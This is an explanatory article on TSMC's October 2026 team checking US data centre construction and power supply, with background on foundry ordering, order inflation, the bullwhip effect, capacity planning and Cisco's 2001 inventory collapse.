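# TSMC's October 2026 check on whether US data centres can use the AI chips being ordered

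## How does a data centre's demand become an order for TSMC?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes computer chips that other companies design, including most of the chips that train and run large AI models. These AI chips are installed in data centres, which are buildings full of servers. A data centre can use as much electricity as a town, and many new ones are being built in the United States. In October 2026 TSMC sent a team there to check on data centre construction and power supply, according to a Russian-language news report, ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026). This is unusual for a chip manufacturer, which normally deals with chip designers rather than data centres.

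### What a foundry does

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC pioneered the business in 1987. It promised then, and repeats in its annual report for 2025, that it designs and sells no chips under its own name, so it never competes with its customers. The promise is commercially valuable because chip designers have to give the factory their most valuable plans and would hesitate to give them to a rival. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

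Foundries count their output in wafers, the discs of silicon on which a factory (a "fab") makes many chips before cutting them apart. TSMC's fabs could produce the equivalent of more than 17 million 12-inch wafers in 2025. AI accelerators, the chips built to train or run AI models, are very large, so each wafer yields few of them. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. The largest area that a standard chip-printing machine can expose at once is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it holds at most about 80 chips of that size. The actual number is lower because rectangular chips don't fill a round disc and some chips are faulty.

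Chipmaking technology moves in generations, which TSMC labels N7, N5, N3 and N2. The numbers once referred to a length in nanometres but are now little more than names. Chips made with a newer generation run faster or use less power for the same work. The leading edge in 2026 is mainly N3 and N2, and N2 entered high-volume production only at the end of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, N2 brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, N3 30%, N5 33% and N7 11%, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

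Some AI chips use older processes in that range. Heise's *Chip manufacturing* noted that Nvidia was still using N4, an improved version of N5, for its accelerators when TSMC reported its results for the end of 2025. So a shortage of AI chips can come from a shortage of N5 capacity as well as N3. Both were full in the second quarter of 2026, which TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributed to strong demand for AI server chips.

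TSMC took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against about 6% for Samsung in second place, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). TSMC's own figure for 2025 is 40%, but it measures a wider industry that includes packaging, testing and companies that make chips they design themselves. For the most advanced chips, TSMC's share is over 90%, according to the Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026).

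This has more to do with TSMC's volume and yield than with always being first. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, when TSMC's first was not due until the third. Yield is the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, and Counterpoint Research still names it as what Samsung has to improve to win advanced orders.

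Changing foundry is also slow. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in January 2026 that a chip designer needs two or three years to make full use of a new process, and another one or two to reach volume production. Wei has an obvious interest in saying this, but his account is consistent with customers' continued willingness to wait for capacity at TSMC through a long shortage.

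### From a computing contract to a wafer

An AI company that wants a large amount of computing power often goes to a cloud provider, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which owns or rents data centres and sells the use of them. If the cloud provider has no room, it plans a new data centre and then runs two largely separate projects. One is to get land, permits and a supply of electricity, and to construct the building and its cooling. The other is to buy the machines that go inside.

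The accelerators are the core of the second project. The cloud provider can buy them from a designer such as Nvidia or AMD, or design its own, usually with help from a specialist such as Broadcom. The choice makes only a limited difference to TSMC because it manufactures both kinds, as TechSoda's newsletter article *TSMC Q1 Earnings* observed.

Nvidia is the largest of these designers. In *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, the analyst firm Creative Strategies projects that Nvidia will account for about $33 billion of TSMC's revenue in 2026, or 22%, overtaking Apple, which will account for 18%. Those figures imply total revenue of about $150 billion, but TSMC's July forecast of growth slightly above 40% implies more than $170 billion, so the exact shares are probably out of date.

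The designer then needs wafers from TSMC, as well as advanced packaging, the step that joins processor chips and memory into one unit. TSMC's main packaging method for accelerators is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The processor chips sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin connecting layer, which carries data between them far faster than wiring on a circuit board could. TSMC offers several versions, which differ mainly in what that layer is made of and how large it can be.

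High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips, which let a processor read a lot of data at once. Memory manufacturers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in their own fabs, but some of the work still goes to TSMC. Each stack rests on a controlling chip called the base die. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei listed base dies among the products competing for N3 capacity.

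A data centre cannot use a wafer without packaging, and packaging has been as hard to get as wafers. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He even welcomed a competing method, Intel's EMIB-T, on the grounds that more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. He also mentioned a shortage of the machines that test finished chips.

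The finished accelerators go to companies that build servers. The servers also need ordinary processors, networking equipment, more memory, racks, cooling and power-management chips. Wei said in July that power-management chips, which are made with much older processes, were also in short supply. The two projects meet only when the servers are installed in the building, which must be ready to run them.

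### Forecasts come before orders

The designers forecast what cloud providers will want and talk to TSMC about capacity long before anyone orders particular chips. If each company in the chain waited for the one before it, the accelerators would arrive years late. In January 2026, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that TSMC now engages with customers at least two to three years in advance.

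Engaging with TSMC is a much weaker commitment than placing an order. In its annual report for 2024, quoted by TechSoda, TSMC wrote that foundry customers "generally do not place purchase orders far in advance", because designs change too fast. Some customers do pay to reserve a set amount of capacity. They prepaid NT$291.1 billion (roughly $9 billion) in 2024, when TSMC's capital spending on fabs, machines and other long-lived assets was $29.8 billion. TSMC either refunds the money or credits it towards later bills, on terms agreed with the customer. TSMC therefore holds some cash to back its customers' promises, but it bases a large part of what it builds on forecasts.

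### How long each step takes

The table compares lead times. The first three rows come from what Wei told analysts during 2026. The others are rules of thumb, and actual times vary a lot with the chip and the site.

| Step | Who mainly commits the money | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a new process, building fabs for it and reaching high volume | TSMC | Five to seven years |
| Building a fab for an existing process | TSMC | Two to three years, then one to two more to reach full output |
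| Preparing a chip design for an advanced process | The designer | Two to three years, then one to two more to reach volume |
| Making a leading-edge wafer | The designer, through its order | Several months |
| Packaging and testing the chips | The designer, through its order | Several weeks |
| Building a data centre | The cloud provider or its landlord | About one to three years |
| Connecting it to the grid | The cloud provider and the utility | From about a year to well over five |

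Once a fab is running, an order takes months. Almost all the wait is for the fab to start production, and a customer cannot shorten it by paying more in the year it needs the chips. TSMC's plans for N3 show how long this takes. In April it announced a new N3 fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, to start volume production in the first half of 2027. Its second Arizona fab was already built by then but will not reach volume production until the second half of 2027. A second fab in Japan follows in 2028.

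Until those open, TSMC is raising the output of existing lines and converting N5 equipment to make N3 wafers. Conversion is quicker than construction, but it takes capacity from N5, which TrendForce found to be just as full.

Securing electricity for a data centre can take as long as building a fab, or longer. Wei said in January that one cloud provider had told him it began planning its power supply five or six years earlier. This is one unnamed buyer's account, passed on by its supplier, so it can't be generalised to every project. A company that started in 2020 or 2021 also joined a much shorter queue for a grid connection than one applying now.

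### TSMC has to commit first

In January TSMC planned to spend between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026 on fabs, machines and other long-lived assets. By July it had raised that to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Wei said in January that the spending would add almost no output in 2026 and a little in 2027. He was aiming at supply for 2028 and 2029.

A data centre that takes one to three years to build and opens in 2029 may still be only a plan in 2026, with no foundations and perhaps no agreement with a utility. The sites that are visibly half finished in late 2026 will mostly take chips from fabs that TSMC has already built. TSMC therefore has to judge demand for the fabs it is paying for now by assessing data centres that nobody has started building.

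TSMC also has to judge its customers' forecasts from a distance. Nvidia and AMD place the orders, but they generally don't build the data centres or negotiate with the power companies. That is done by the cloud providers, which TSMC calls its "customers' customers". The AI companies whose plans led to the orders may be a further step removed. A chip designer can report in good faith that its chips are sold out and still not know whether a substation in Texas will be ready on time. The forecasts may also be too high because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order are tempted to ask for more than they need.

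By January, Wei said, cloud providers were also approaching TSMC directly to ask for capacity, which gives TSMC a chance to ask them questions. TSMC can also put off some decisions. When it announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona in July, Wei declined to give a firm schedule and said the timing would depend on the market and on customers' demand. In Japan, TSMC had started building its second fab by January without settling which technology would go into it, and chose N3 only later.

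An N3 line can make phone processors as well as accelerators, so TSMC could still use a fab built for AI if AI orders fell, but phone orders could not fill the gap if the AI growth it forecasts failed to arrive. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators along with ordinary server and PC chips, made up 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while smartphones made up 22%. In January TSMC forecast that its accelerator revenue would grow at a mid-to-high-fifties percentage rate each year from 2024 to 2029, which compounds to about nine or ten times the starting level.

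A delay at a data centre would also take some time to affect TSMC. The designer pays for its wafers and packaging whether or not the data centre has power. If it has none, unused accelerators pile up at the designer, the server maker or the cloud provider, while TSMC's sales still look healthy. Those companies order less later, as they use up their stock. By then the new fabs may be open, and their machines cost TSMC nearly as much idle as running.

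## What did TSMC say it checked in October 2026?

TSMC disclosed the check on 15 October 2026, on its quarterly call with analysts. Wei read a prepared statement about how TSMC decides how much capacity to build, which included two sentences on data centres. He said that TSMC plans capacity closely with its customers and their customers, and that it had now also sent its own team to check construction progress and power supply at US data centres. He said the feedback so far was good and the cloud providers were well prepared.

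This is a translation from a Chinese version of the call, which Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) published in *台积电法说会* on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Wei's English may have differed in detail, so the exact wording can't be relied on heavily. The substance is more secure, because a Korean report on the call, Park Ji-eun's (박지은, 2026) *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, also describes a team that went to inspect US power supply and data centre development.

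Wei mentioned only construction and power. He did not say the team had looked at whether the data centres had enough paying users, or enough memory and networking equipment. He spoke only about the United States, although data centres elsewhere also use TSMC's chips. He said cloud providers were well prepared, which may leave out AI companies that are having their own sites built.

"Feedback" could mean what the team saw at the sites or what the cloud providers told it. A cloud provider that wants chips has a reason to assure TSMC that its building will be ready, but it would struggle to hide a missing substation from a visitor. If the team mostly held meetings, the check added less to what TSMC could learn from its usual conversations with these companies.

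TSMC's check must have started before 15 October, because Wei had some feedback by then, although ServerNews wrote that TSMC "is sending" specialists. The phrase "so far" suggests that the check had not finished.

Wei then said that TSMC also estimates demand both from the top down and from the bottom up, and keeps revising the result. He added that advanced chips take so long to design that TSMC already has a fairly clear view of its customers' product plans for several years. He concluded that TSMC remained confident in AI as a long-term trend and was doing all it could to expand. It had nearly 20 factories under construction, and over the next few years it would build 13 in Taiwan, for advanced processes and packaging, and five or six abroad. So investors heard about the data centre check as one of several reasons to trust this building programme.

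### Laura Chen's question

Laura Chen, the first analyst to ask a question, wanted to know how fast TSMC now expected its AI revenue to grow, and how it weighed customers' requests for capacity against everything that might stop them from using the chips. She listed data centre power, recent funding problems, high-bandwidth memory, ABF, advanced packaging and the lasers used in networking. ABF is an insulating film in the small boards that packaged chips sit on, and the lasers carry data between machines over optical fibre. She also asked how TSMC would change its allocation of capacity and reduce the risk of overbuilding if such shortages left chip supply out of step with the actual progress of AI.

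Chen's list is much longer than the two items Wei said the team had checked, and a shortage of memory alone could leave a finished building idle.

According to Park, TSMC replied that demand for AI chips was very strong and that it had seen no sign of a slowdown. It said that its capacity plans already allow for cloud providers' capital spending and finances, data centre construction and power supply. After allowing for these, TSMC still assessed demand as higher than supply, and it was working to narrow the gap. ServerNews adds that TSMC allows for packaging limits and memory shortages.

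This is a stronger claim than saying the order book is full, because customers may order chips they will have nowhere to install. TSMC says it has allowed for such obstacles and still can't meet the remaining demand. But it gave no figure for the allowance, so outsiders can't tell whether it discounted customers' requests by 5% or 40%, or how close the remaining demand is to supply.

Part of Chen's question seems to have gone unanswered. Neither Park nor ServerNews reports a new growth rate for AI revenue. They also don't report an answer to the part about overbuilding, which was what TSMC would do if chips began to arrive before the buildings were ready.

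### Did TSMC say supply would be tighter in 2027?

Press accounts disagree on whether TSMC said supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Park reports that TSMC expects it to be, because customers' demand keeps growing. ServerNews, drawing on a report in the British technology publication The Register, writes that TSMC did not directly answer whether the wafer shortage would get worse in 2027.

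Wei did not compare the two years in his prepared statement, so it does not settle the matter. He said that annual capacity for the N2 family of processes would more than double in 2027. He also said that TSMC was being cautious in its business planning for 2027, but he attributed this to component prices and economic uncertainty hurting consumer products, not to AI data centres.

So if TSMC made the forecast, it did so while answering questions. Both reports could be right, since an executive can avoid a direct question and still say something similar in another answer. But Park paraphrases the forecast, so it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed. The two accounts agree that demand exceeded supply in October 2026.

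TSMC's building plans are better evidence of what it expects. On the call it announced another N3 fab in Tainan, which should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, a year after the one it announced in April. Wei said TSMC does not normally add capacity for a process once it has reached its target, so it would have little reason to build this fab if it expected the N3 shortage to end during 2027. It also brought forward volume production at its second Arizona fab slightly, to the third quarter of 2027.

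TSMC kept its 2026 capital spending forecast at $60 billion to $64 billion and said it was too early to give a figure for later years. Analysts expect spending to rise further. Zhang, citing Bloomberg, gives an average forecast of $75 billion for 2027, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

### Readiness and need

The Register published a story on 15 October about TSMC sending scouts to check whether America's data centres "can deliver", as the link in ServerNews shows. ServerNews credited that story the next day, but its own headline translates roughly as "TSMC is sending 'scouts' to the US to assess whether data centres there really need so many chips". The article itself is mostly about construction and electricity. In it, Ruslan Avdeev wrote that TSMC's decisions on further expansion depend on whether data centres are ready to use the new components.

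A data centre is ready when it has the building, cooling and powered capacity to run the chips that arrive. Powered capacity is the electrical load the finished site can draw now, not the load its owner has planned or applied for. Whether anyone needs the chips depends on how much useful work there is for them and whether someone will pay enough for that work to cover the chips' cost.

Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of powered capacity and each accelerator uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The site can then run 50,000 accelerators. A visitor can check the capacity by looking at the substation and the agreement with the utility. If the visitor also knows that the owner has ordered 80,000 accelerators for the site, they can work out that 30,000 will have to wait.

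But an inspection of the site would not show whether 50,000 accelerators will be busy in 2029. To judge that, TSMC would need to know how much of the cloud provider's existing computing capacity is in use, how firm its contracts with AI companies are, and how much those companies earn from their own users.

TSMC would probably lose less if data centres lacked power than if they lacked customers. A cloud provider that has customers waiting but no electricity may postpone its orders, though it will probably want the chips once the power arrives. A provider with power but too few customers has no reason to order more chips until it has found work for the ones it owns, which could take years.

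A data centre's readiness gives TSMC some evidence that the chips are needed, because a company that spends its own money on a building, cooling and a grid connection presumably expects to fill it. The company could still be wrong, and so could its competitors, who are all relying on much the same growth in AI.

ServerNews's headline therefore has some basis, because TSMC wants to know how many chips to make, and Wei presented the check as part of its planning for long-term demand. But nothing in Wei's remarks supports the impression a reader would get from the headline alone, that TSMC doubted whether its customers had any use for the chips and went to America to find out.

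Wei did argue that the chips are needed, but his argument was unrelated to the team's findings. He said that AI use was moving from chatbots towards agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and that this increased demand for ordinary processors as well as accelerators. He also expected open-source models, which anyone can download and run, to make AI more efficient and easier to adopt, and so to increase demand for advanced chips. Both arguments are plausible, but he gave no usage figures for either in his statement.

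### The team in Texas

On the same call, Wei said TSMC was considering places outside Arizona for new US fabs and had sent a separate team to evaluate Texas. According to Huang Weibo's (黃偉柏, 2026) *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜*, a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, big American customers kept asking for more capacity and the US government was offering help. TSMC had not yet decided to invest in Texas.

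The Texas team was assessing whether TSMC could expand its own production there. The data centre team was checking other companies' buildings, which will use chips from TSMC's existing fabs as well as any new ones. A good report from Texas would mean that TSMC could make more chips there, but would not show whether data centres could use them.

Texas got much more attention. It was the subject of the ABC News story and of Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Terafab is a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build in the state. But Monica Chen (2026), an analyst at the trade newspaper Digitimes, reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply chain sources thought TSMC's increasingly open use of its bargaining power was the more important message of the call.

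### The results and the sell-off

TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, above the top of its forecast and 41% more than a year earlier. Park reports that net profit rose 69% to NT$763 billion, the sixth record quarter in a row. The table compares the third quarter with the second. Process shares are percentages of wafer revenue, and the second-quarter revenue and margin are calculated from the changes TSMC reported.

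| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
| Gross margin | 67.7% | 66.4% |
| N2 | 3% | 8% |
| N3 | 30% | 33% |
| N5 | 33% | 28% |
| N7 | 11% | 10% |
| High-performance computing, share of revenue | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphones, share of revenue | 22% | 21% |

Sales of N2 wafers roughly tripled in three months. They were also the main reason the margin fell, because a new process is less profitable while production is still building up. High-performance computing revenue grew 22% over the quarter.

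TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion. The midpoint is 58% above the same quarter of 2025 and about 6% above what analysts had expected, according to Zhang. TSMC also raised its growth forecast for 2026 from slightly above 40% to about 44%.

TSMC's inventory fell by five days, to 82 days' worth, which it said was mainly because it had shipped more wafers. These figures show how quickly chips were leaving TSMC, but not whether the chips were then in use.

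Share prices fell that day despite the results. Chen Qi'an (陳祈安, 2026) reported in *台積電獲利創新高，股價卻遇逆風* that Taiwan's main stock index lost 1,655 points. The fall was almost certainly not a reaction to what Wei said on the call, because Taiwan's stock exchange closes at 1.30 p.m. and TSMC normally starts its earnings calls at 2 p.m.

TSMC's US-listed shares give a better idea of the reaction. They were down nearly 3% at one point in overnight trading, but Zhang reports that the loss shrank to 0.6% as details of the results came out. They still fell on the day, amid what Deutscher described as a wider sell-off in AI stocks (*TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*, 2026).

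Shares in Samsung, SK Hynix, Tokyo Electron and the memory chip maker Kioxia also fell sharply. Park attributes the selling to fears of higher US interest rates, calls to slow AI development, and doubts about whether AI companies could earn a return on their data centres or keep raising money for them. A team checking construction and power could do little to calm investors who were worried about money. TSMC said it also considers its customers' finances, but it did not say the team had looked into them.

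### What TSMC has not disclosed

In his statement, Wei did not say how many people were on the team, what expertise they had or when they went. He did not say how many data centres they checked, where these were or who owned them. He also did not say whether the team visited the sites or relied on documents and meetings.

He also gave no figures for the results. Useful figures would have included the powered capacity the team found, the capacity the owners had promised for the same date, and the number of sites running late. Without a standard of comparison, "good" could mean that every project is on schedule, or that most are late but by less than TSMC had feared.

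The choice of sites matters as much as the findings. If the cloud providers chose the sites, they probably showed TSMC their most advanced ones. The same good feedback would be much more informative if TSMC had picked at random from the sites its chips are meant for.

TSMC has a reasonable motive for keeping most of this private. A cloud provider's data centre opening dates and power contracts are valuable to its competitors, many of which also depend on TSMC for chips. TSMC could still have published aggregate figures, such as the share of planned capacity that already had power, without naming any company.

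TSMC had apparently said nothing more about the check by early December. On 4 December it announced a further $100 billion for US chip infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). Good news from the data centres could explain the investment, but so could the pressure from American customers and the government help that Wei described in October. Analysts will probably get their next chance to ask about the team in January 2027, when TSMC normally reports its fourth-quarter results.

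## Why might chip orders exceed what data centres will use?

Customers often order more of a scarce product than they need because they expect to receive only part of their order. This practice, called order inflation, can make a shortage look several times larger than it is. TSMC reported in October 2026 that demand for AI chips exceeded supply. If those orders are inflated, TSMC could lose money by building factories to meet them.

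### How a shortage inflates orders

Suppose two buyers need 60 units each, but the supplier can make only 90 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 60, each gets 45. If one orders 120 and the other orders 60, the first gets the 60 it needs and the second gets 30. Both learn to order 120, and each gets 45 again. Orders now total 240 units although the buyers still need only 120, so the shortage appears to be 150 units when it is actually 30.

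The buyers have no obvious reason to stop at 120. A buyer whose rival orders 120 would have to order 240 to get its 60, and the rival could then raise its own order. The risk of receiving everything they ordered restrains them. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) includes this risk in its model of the "rationing game". Several identical retailers place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If output falls short, the manufacturer shares it in proportion to orders. If there is enough, each retailer gets its full order and bears the cost of whatever it can't sell.

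Each retailer picks the order that minimises its own expected cost, given what the others order. Lee and colleagues prove that all of them order more than they would if supply were unlimited. Nobody in the model panics or miscalculates, so calmer or better-informed managers would still over-order.

A rumour of a shortage can be enough to inflate orders. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997) describes several occasions in the 1980s when computer makers thought memory chips were running short. Orders rose sharply, but consumption did not. Customers ordered the same chips from several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Something similar happened when Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer. Its managers could not tell real orders from padded ones, and many resellers cancelled orders once the rationing ended. The surplus stock and unnecessary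 capacity cost Hewlett-Packard millions of dollars.

A supplier can share its output under a rule that leads buyers to order exactly what they need, but *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) shows that no such rule maximises the buyers' total profit. Under a rule that rewards exaggerated orders, the supplier may build more capacity than it would if buyers were honest. Its capacity will still look much too small beside the orders it receives, so it can have a full order book even if it has built too much.

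General Motors has long avoided the problem by sharing scarce cars among dealers according to their past sales. But in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999), Lariviere and Cachon find that under such a system buyers increase their sales when demand is low, to get a bigger share later. If TSMC favoured loyal customers in this way, a chip designer might keep its orders up in a year of low demand to protect its share of chips in the next shortage.

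### Why the error grows along the chain

Order inflation is one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales and the swings grow at each step back up the supply chain. Procter & Gamble gave the effect its name after studying orders for its nappies. Babies used nappies at a steady rate, but distributors' orders fluctuated a lot, and the company's orders for materials fluctuated even more.

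Lee and colleagues also blame bulk ordering and temporary discounts, which have little to do with AI chips. Forecasting is more relevant. When a company's sales rise, it has to replace what it sold, and it orders extra because it expects sales to stay high until the next delivery arrives. The longer delivery takes, the more extra stock it needs.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose 80% of any change in demand carries over from one period to the next, and sales rise from 100 units to 110. If deliveries are immediate, the company orders 110 plus 0.8 × 10, or 118. If they take seven periods, it has to add up the expected effect over eight periods:

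110 + (0.8 + 0.8² + ... + 0.8⁸) × 10 ≈ 143

A 10% rise in sales has become a 43% rise in orders. A fall in sales from 100 to 90 would likewise cut orders to about 57. If the supplier treats these orders as its own demand and forecasts in the same way, its orders will swing even more. These swings are a serious risk for chips because new fabs take so long to build.

The model describes shops restocking goods, whereas AI accelerators last for years, which adds another source of swings in orders. For example, a cloud provider with 100,000 accelerators might want 150,000 next year and 200,000 the year after. Ignoring replacements, it would buy 50,000 each year. If it then wanted 210,000 the following year, it would buy only 10,000. Its purchases would fall by 80% even though its computing capacity was still growing by 5%.

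Field data confirm that scarcity makes the bullwhip effect worse, though not hugely. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* uses records of 3,251 products from 73 stores with a single supplier over 1,370 days. When the supplier ran short, the stores rushed to build up their own stocks, which raised measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. A cloud provider probably has more to lose from a shortage than a shop does, so the effect could be larger for accelerators, but these data can't show by how much.

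### Other ways to count the same demand twice

Orders can also exceed real demand even when no buyer exaggerates. An AI company that wants a large amount of computing may negotiate with three cloud providers, and each may plan to buy accelerators in case it wins the contract. Chip designers then hear about three projects when there is only one. This happened in the market for internet equipment around 2000. According to ICMR's case study *Cisco Systems*, when three manufacturers competed to build 10,000 routers, chipmakers saw what looked like demand for 30,000.

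A chip designer can't easily place the same order with TSMC and Samsung, because it has to adapt each design to one foundry's process. That makes simple double ordering less likely at TSMC than it was in the memory market of the 1980s. But a cloud provider could ask both Nvidia and AMD to cover the same need, and TSMC would then receive two honest forecasts for the same chips.

Developers also apply for grid connections at several sites for the same project. A company that wants one data centre may apply to utilities in three states and build wherever it gets power first. The duplicate applications inflate any estimate of future demand that adds up planned data centres or requests for electricity, but they do not directly inflate TSMC's orders, because the company will buy chips for only one site.

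Finally, chips may arrive before the building is ready, in which case the buyer needs everything it ordered, but later than expected. The delay reduces later orders. It is also expensive, because accelerators go out of date in storage. An accelerator with a useful life of five years would lose a fifth of it during a year in a warehouse.

### What holds orders down

Buyers exaggerate their forecasts less when they have to pay for the excess. Lee and colleagues describe a common type of contract in which the buyer sends its first forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it can change the forecast by up to 30%, and four weeks after that by up to another 15%. The final figure is binding. A buyer that needs 60 units but first forecasts 120 would have to take at least 71, which is 11 more than it needs.

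Prepayments also discourage exaggeration, but how much depends on the terms. If a buyer can reclaim its deposit when it no longer wants the capacity, a padded request costs it only the interest on that money. A non-cancellable order is a much stronger deterrent because the buyer owes the full price whatever happens. Even so, a buyer that is certain to receive only half of what it orders can safely order double.

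These protections also work only if the supplier is willing to enforce them against a customer it wants to keep. Cisco, the American maker of internet equipment, had made firm commitments to its suppliers before demand collapsed in 2001. Its annual report for fiscal 2001 shows that it had reserved $329 million for purchase commitments it then settled, and that its suppliers accepted $129 million less than that.

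TSMC could face the same choice. If a chip designer's cloud customer backs out, the designer may ask TSMC for a delay or a smaller order, and TSMC would have to weigh the money it is owed against years of future business.

A supplier that can see the final buyer's plans has less need to guess at demand. By the 1990s IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple required resellers to report their sales, so that the manufacturers could forecast from those instead of from orders. TSMC could get similar information by comparing the accelerators that chip designers want with the data centres that cloud providers are building. Because it makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, it can also add up competing designers' forecasts and check whether the total is plausible.

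Even a supplier that knows its customers are ordering too much may fill the orders if it feels unable to refuse. In 2000 Solectron, then the world's largest electronics contract manufacturer, supplied every major telecoms equipment company. Dataquest's *Why the Supply Chain Broke Down*, a reprint of a BusinessWeek article, reports that Solectron could tell that autumn that its customers' forecasts were too high, even on the most optimistic assumptions. The customers told it to produce at full speed anyway and promised to pay for any surplus materials. When they cut production, Solectron could not stop deliveries from all its 4,000 suppliers in time, and it ended up with $4.7 billion of inventory.

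TSMC is in a stronger position to refuse orders than Solectron was, because a chip designer that leaves TSMC faces years of redesign, while several large competitors would have taken Solectron's work. But if demand fell short, TSMC would be left with factories, whereas Solectron was left mostly with parts, some of which it could hope to sell or return.

### How much should a chipmaker build?

TSMC has to choose its capacity before it knows what demand will be. The simplest version of this decision is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who has to buy newspapers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. The best quantity satisfies this rule:

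F(q*) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Here q* is the best amount to build, and F(q*) is the probability that demand will be no higher than q*. Cu is the profit the producer loses by building one unit too few, and Co is the money it spends and can't recover when it builds one unit too many.

The rule comes from considering one more unit of capacity. The unit will stand idle with probability F(q), and the producer will use it with probability 1 − F(q). Adding it is worthwhile as long as (1 − F(q)) × Cu is greater than F(q) × Co. At q* the two are equal.

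Suppose a chipmaker sells each unit for $100. It spends $22 on the factory and machines whether or not it makes the unit, and another $12 on materials and electricity if it does. These costs are illustrative, but they give a profit of $66, close to TSMC's recent gross margin of about 66%. Cu, the profit lost on each unit it lacks the capacity to make, is then $66, and Co, the money wasted on each unit of unused capacity, is $22. F(q*) is therefore 66/(66 + 22), or 0.75, so the chipmaker should build until there is a 75% chance that it will have enough capacity.

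The best capacity for the chipmaker is well above its median forecast, which has only a 50% chance of being enough. If the forecast follows a bell curve with a median of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, the best capacity is about 113. The chipmaker should then expect some idle capacity three times out of four, and accept it so that it can meet high demand.

A producer with thin margins should do the opposite. *Why Cisco Fell*, in strategy+business, reports that contract manufacturers around 2000 often had margins of only 3% to 4%. If such a company earned $4 on each unit sold and lost $12 on each unsold unit, F(q*) would be 0.25 and it should build only about 87 units. By this reasoning, Solectron had good reason to ignore its customers, while TSMC should be more willing to build what its customers order.

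The table shows the chipmaker's profit if it builds for the median forecast or follows the rule.

| Demand | Profit with capacity for 100 units | Profit with capacity for 113 units |
|---|---|---|
| 80 units | $4,840 | $4,554 |
| 100 units | $6,600 | $6,314 |
| 113 units or more | $6,600 | $7,458 |

The 13 extra units cost $286 if nobody wants them and earn $858 if customers want them all. But if a chipmaker has capacity for 113 units and its sales drop from 113 to 80, it loses 29% of its revenue and 39% of its profit, because it still pays for the idle machines.

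Overbuilding fabs is cheaper than the formula implies, because an idle fab may fill up two years later, whereas an unsold newspaper is worthless the next day. Building too little may also be cheaper for TSMC than for most companies, because many of its customers will wait. But if a shortage lasted long enough to establish Intel or Samsung as a serious alternative, it could cost TSMC far more than one year's profit.

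The rule's more important weakness is that it depends on an honest forecast. If inflated orders led the chipmaker to estimate median demand at 100 units when it was really 80, it would build 113 instead of about 93. That 20-unit error is larger than the 13 units the rule deliberately adds. Safety margins can also compound. If a cloud provider added 13% to its central estimate, and a chip designer and a foundry each added 13% to the figure they received, the foundry would build 44% more than that estimate.

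### Cisco and the 2001 telecoms bust

Cisco's sales grew very quickly in 2000 as telephone and internet companies expanded their networks. It could not get enough parts, and by October it had $3.8 billion of unfilled orders, according to *Why Cisco Fell*. eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001) reported that Cisco was telling customers late that year to expect a 26-week wait. In response, Cisco stockpiled scarce parts and committed to buying more.

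Many of the orders were duplicates. Customers who were tired of waiting ordered the same equipment from more than one distributor, or from Cisco's competitors as well, and planned to keep whichever delivery came first. Hau Lee, who co-wrote the rationing model, said companies at every level of the supply chain had placed extra orders to protect themselves (Stanford GSB, 2005).

John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, said growth went from 70% to below zero in January 2001. Quarterly sales fell from $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion in the three months to April, and customers cancelled orders. On 16 April 2001, Cisco announced about 8,500 job cuts, including temporary and contract workers. It then wrote off $2.25 billion of surplus inventory and purchase commitments. By the end of July it had found a use for only $49 million of the written-off stock. Its gross margin on products fell from 64.9%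 to 47.9% over the fiscal year.

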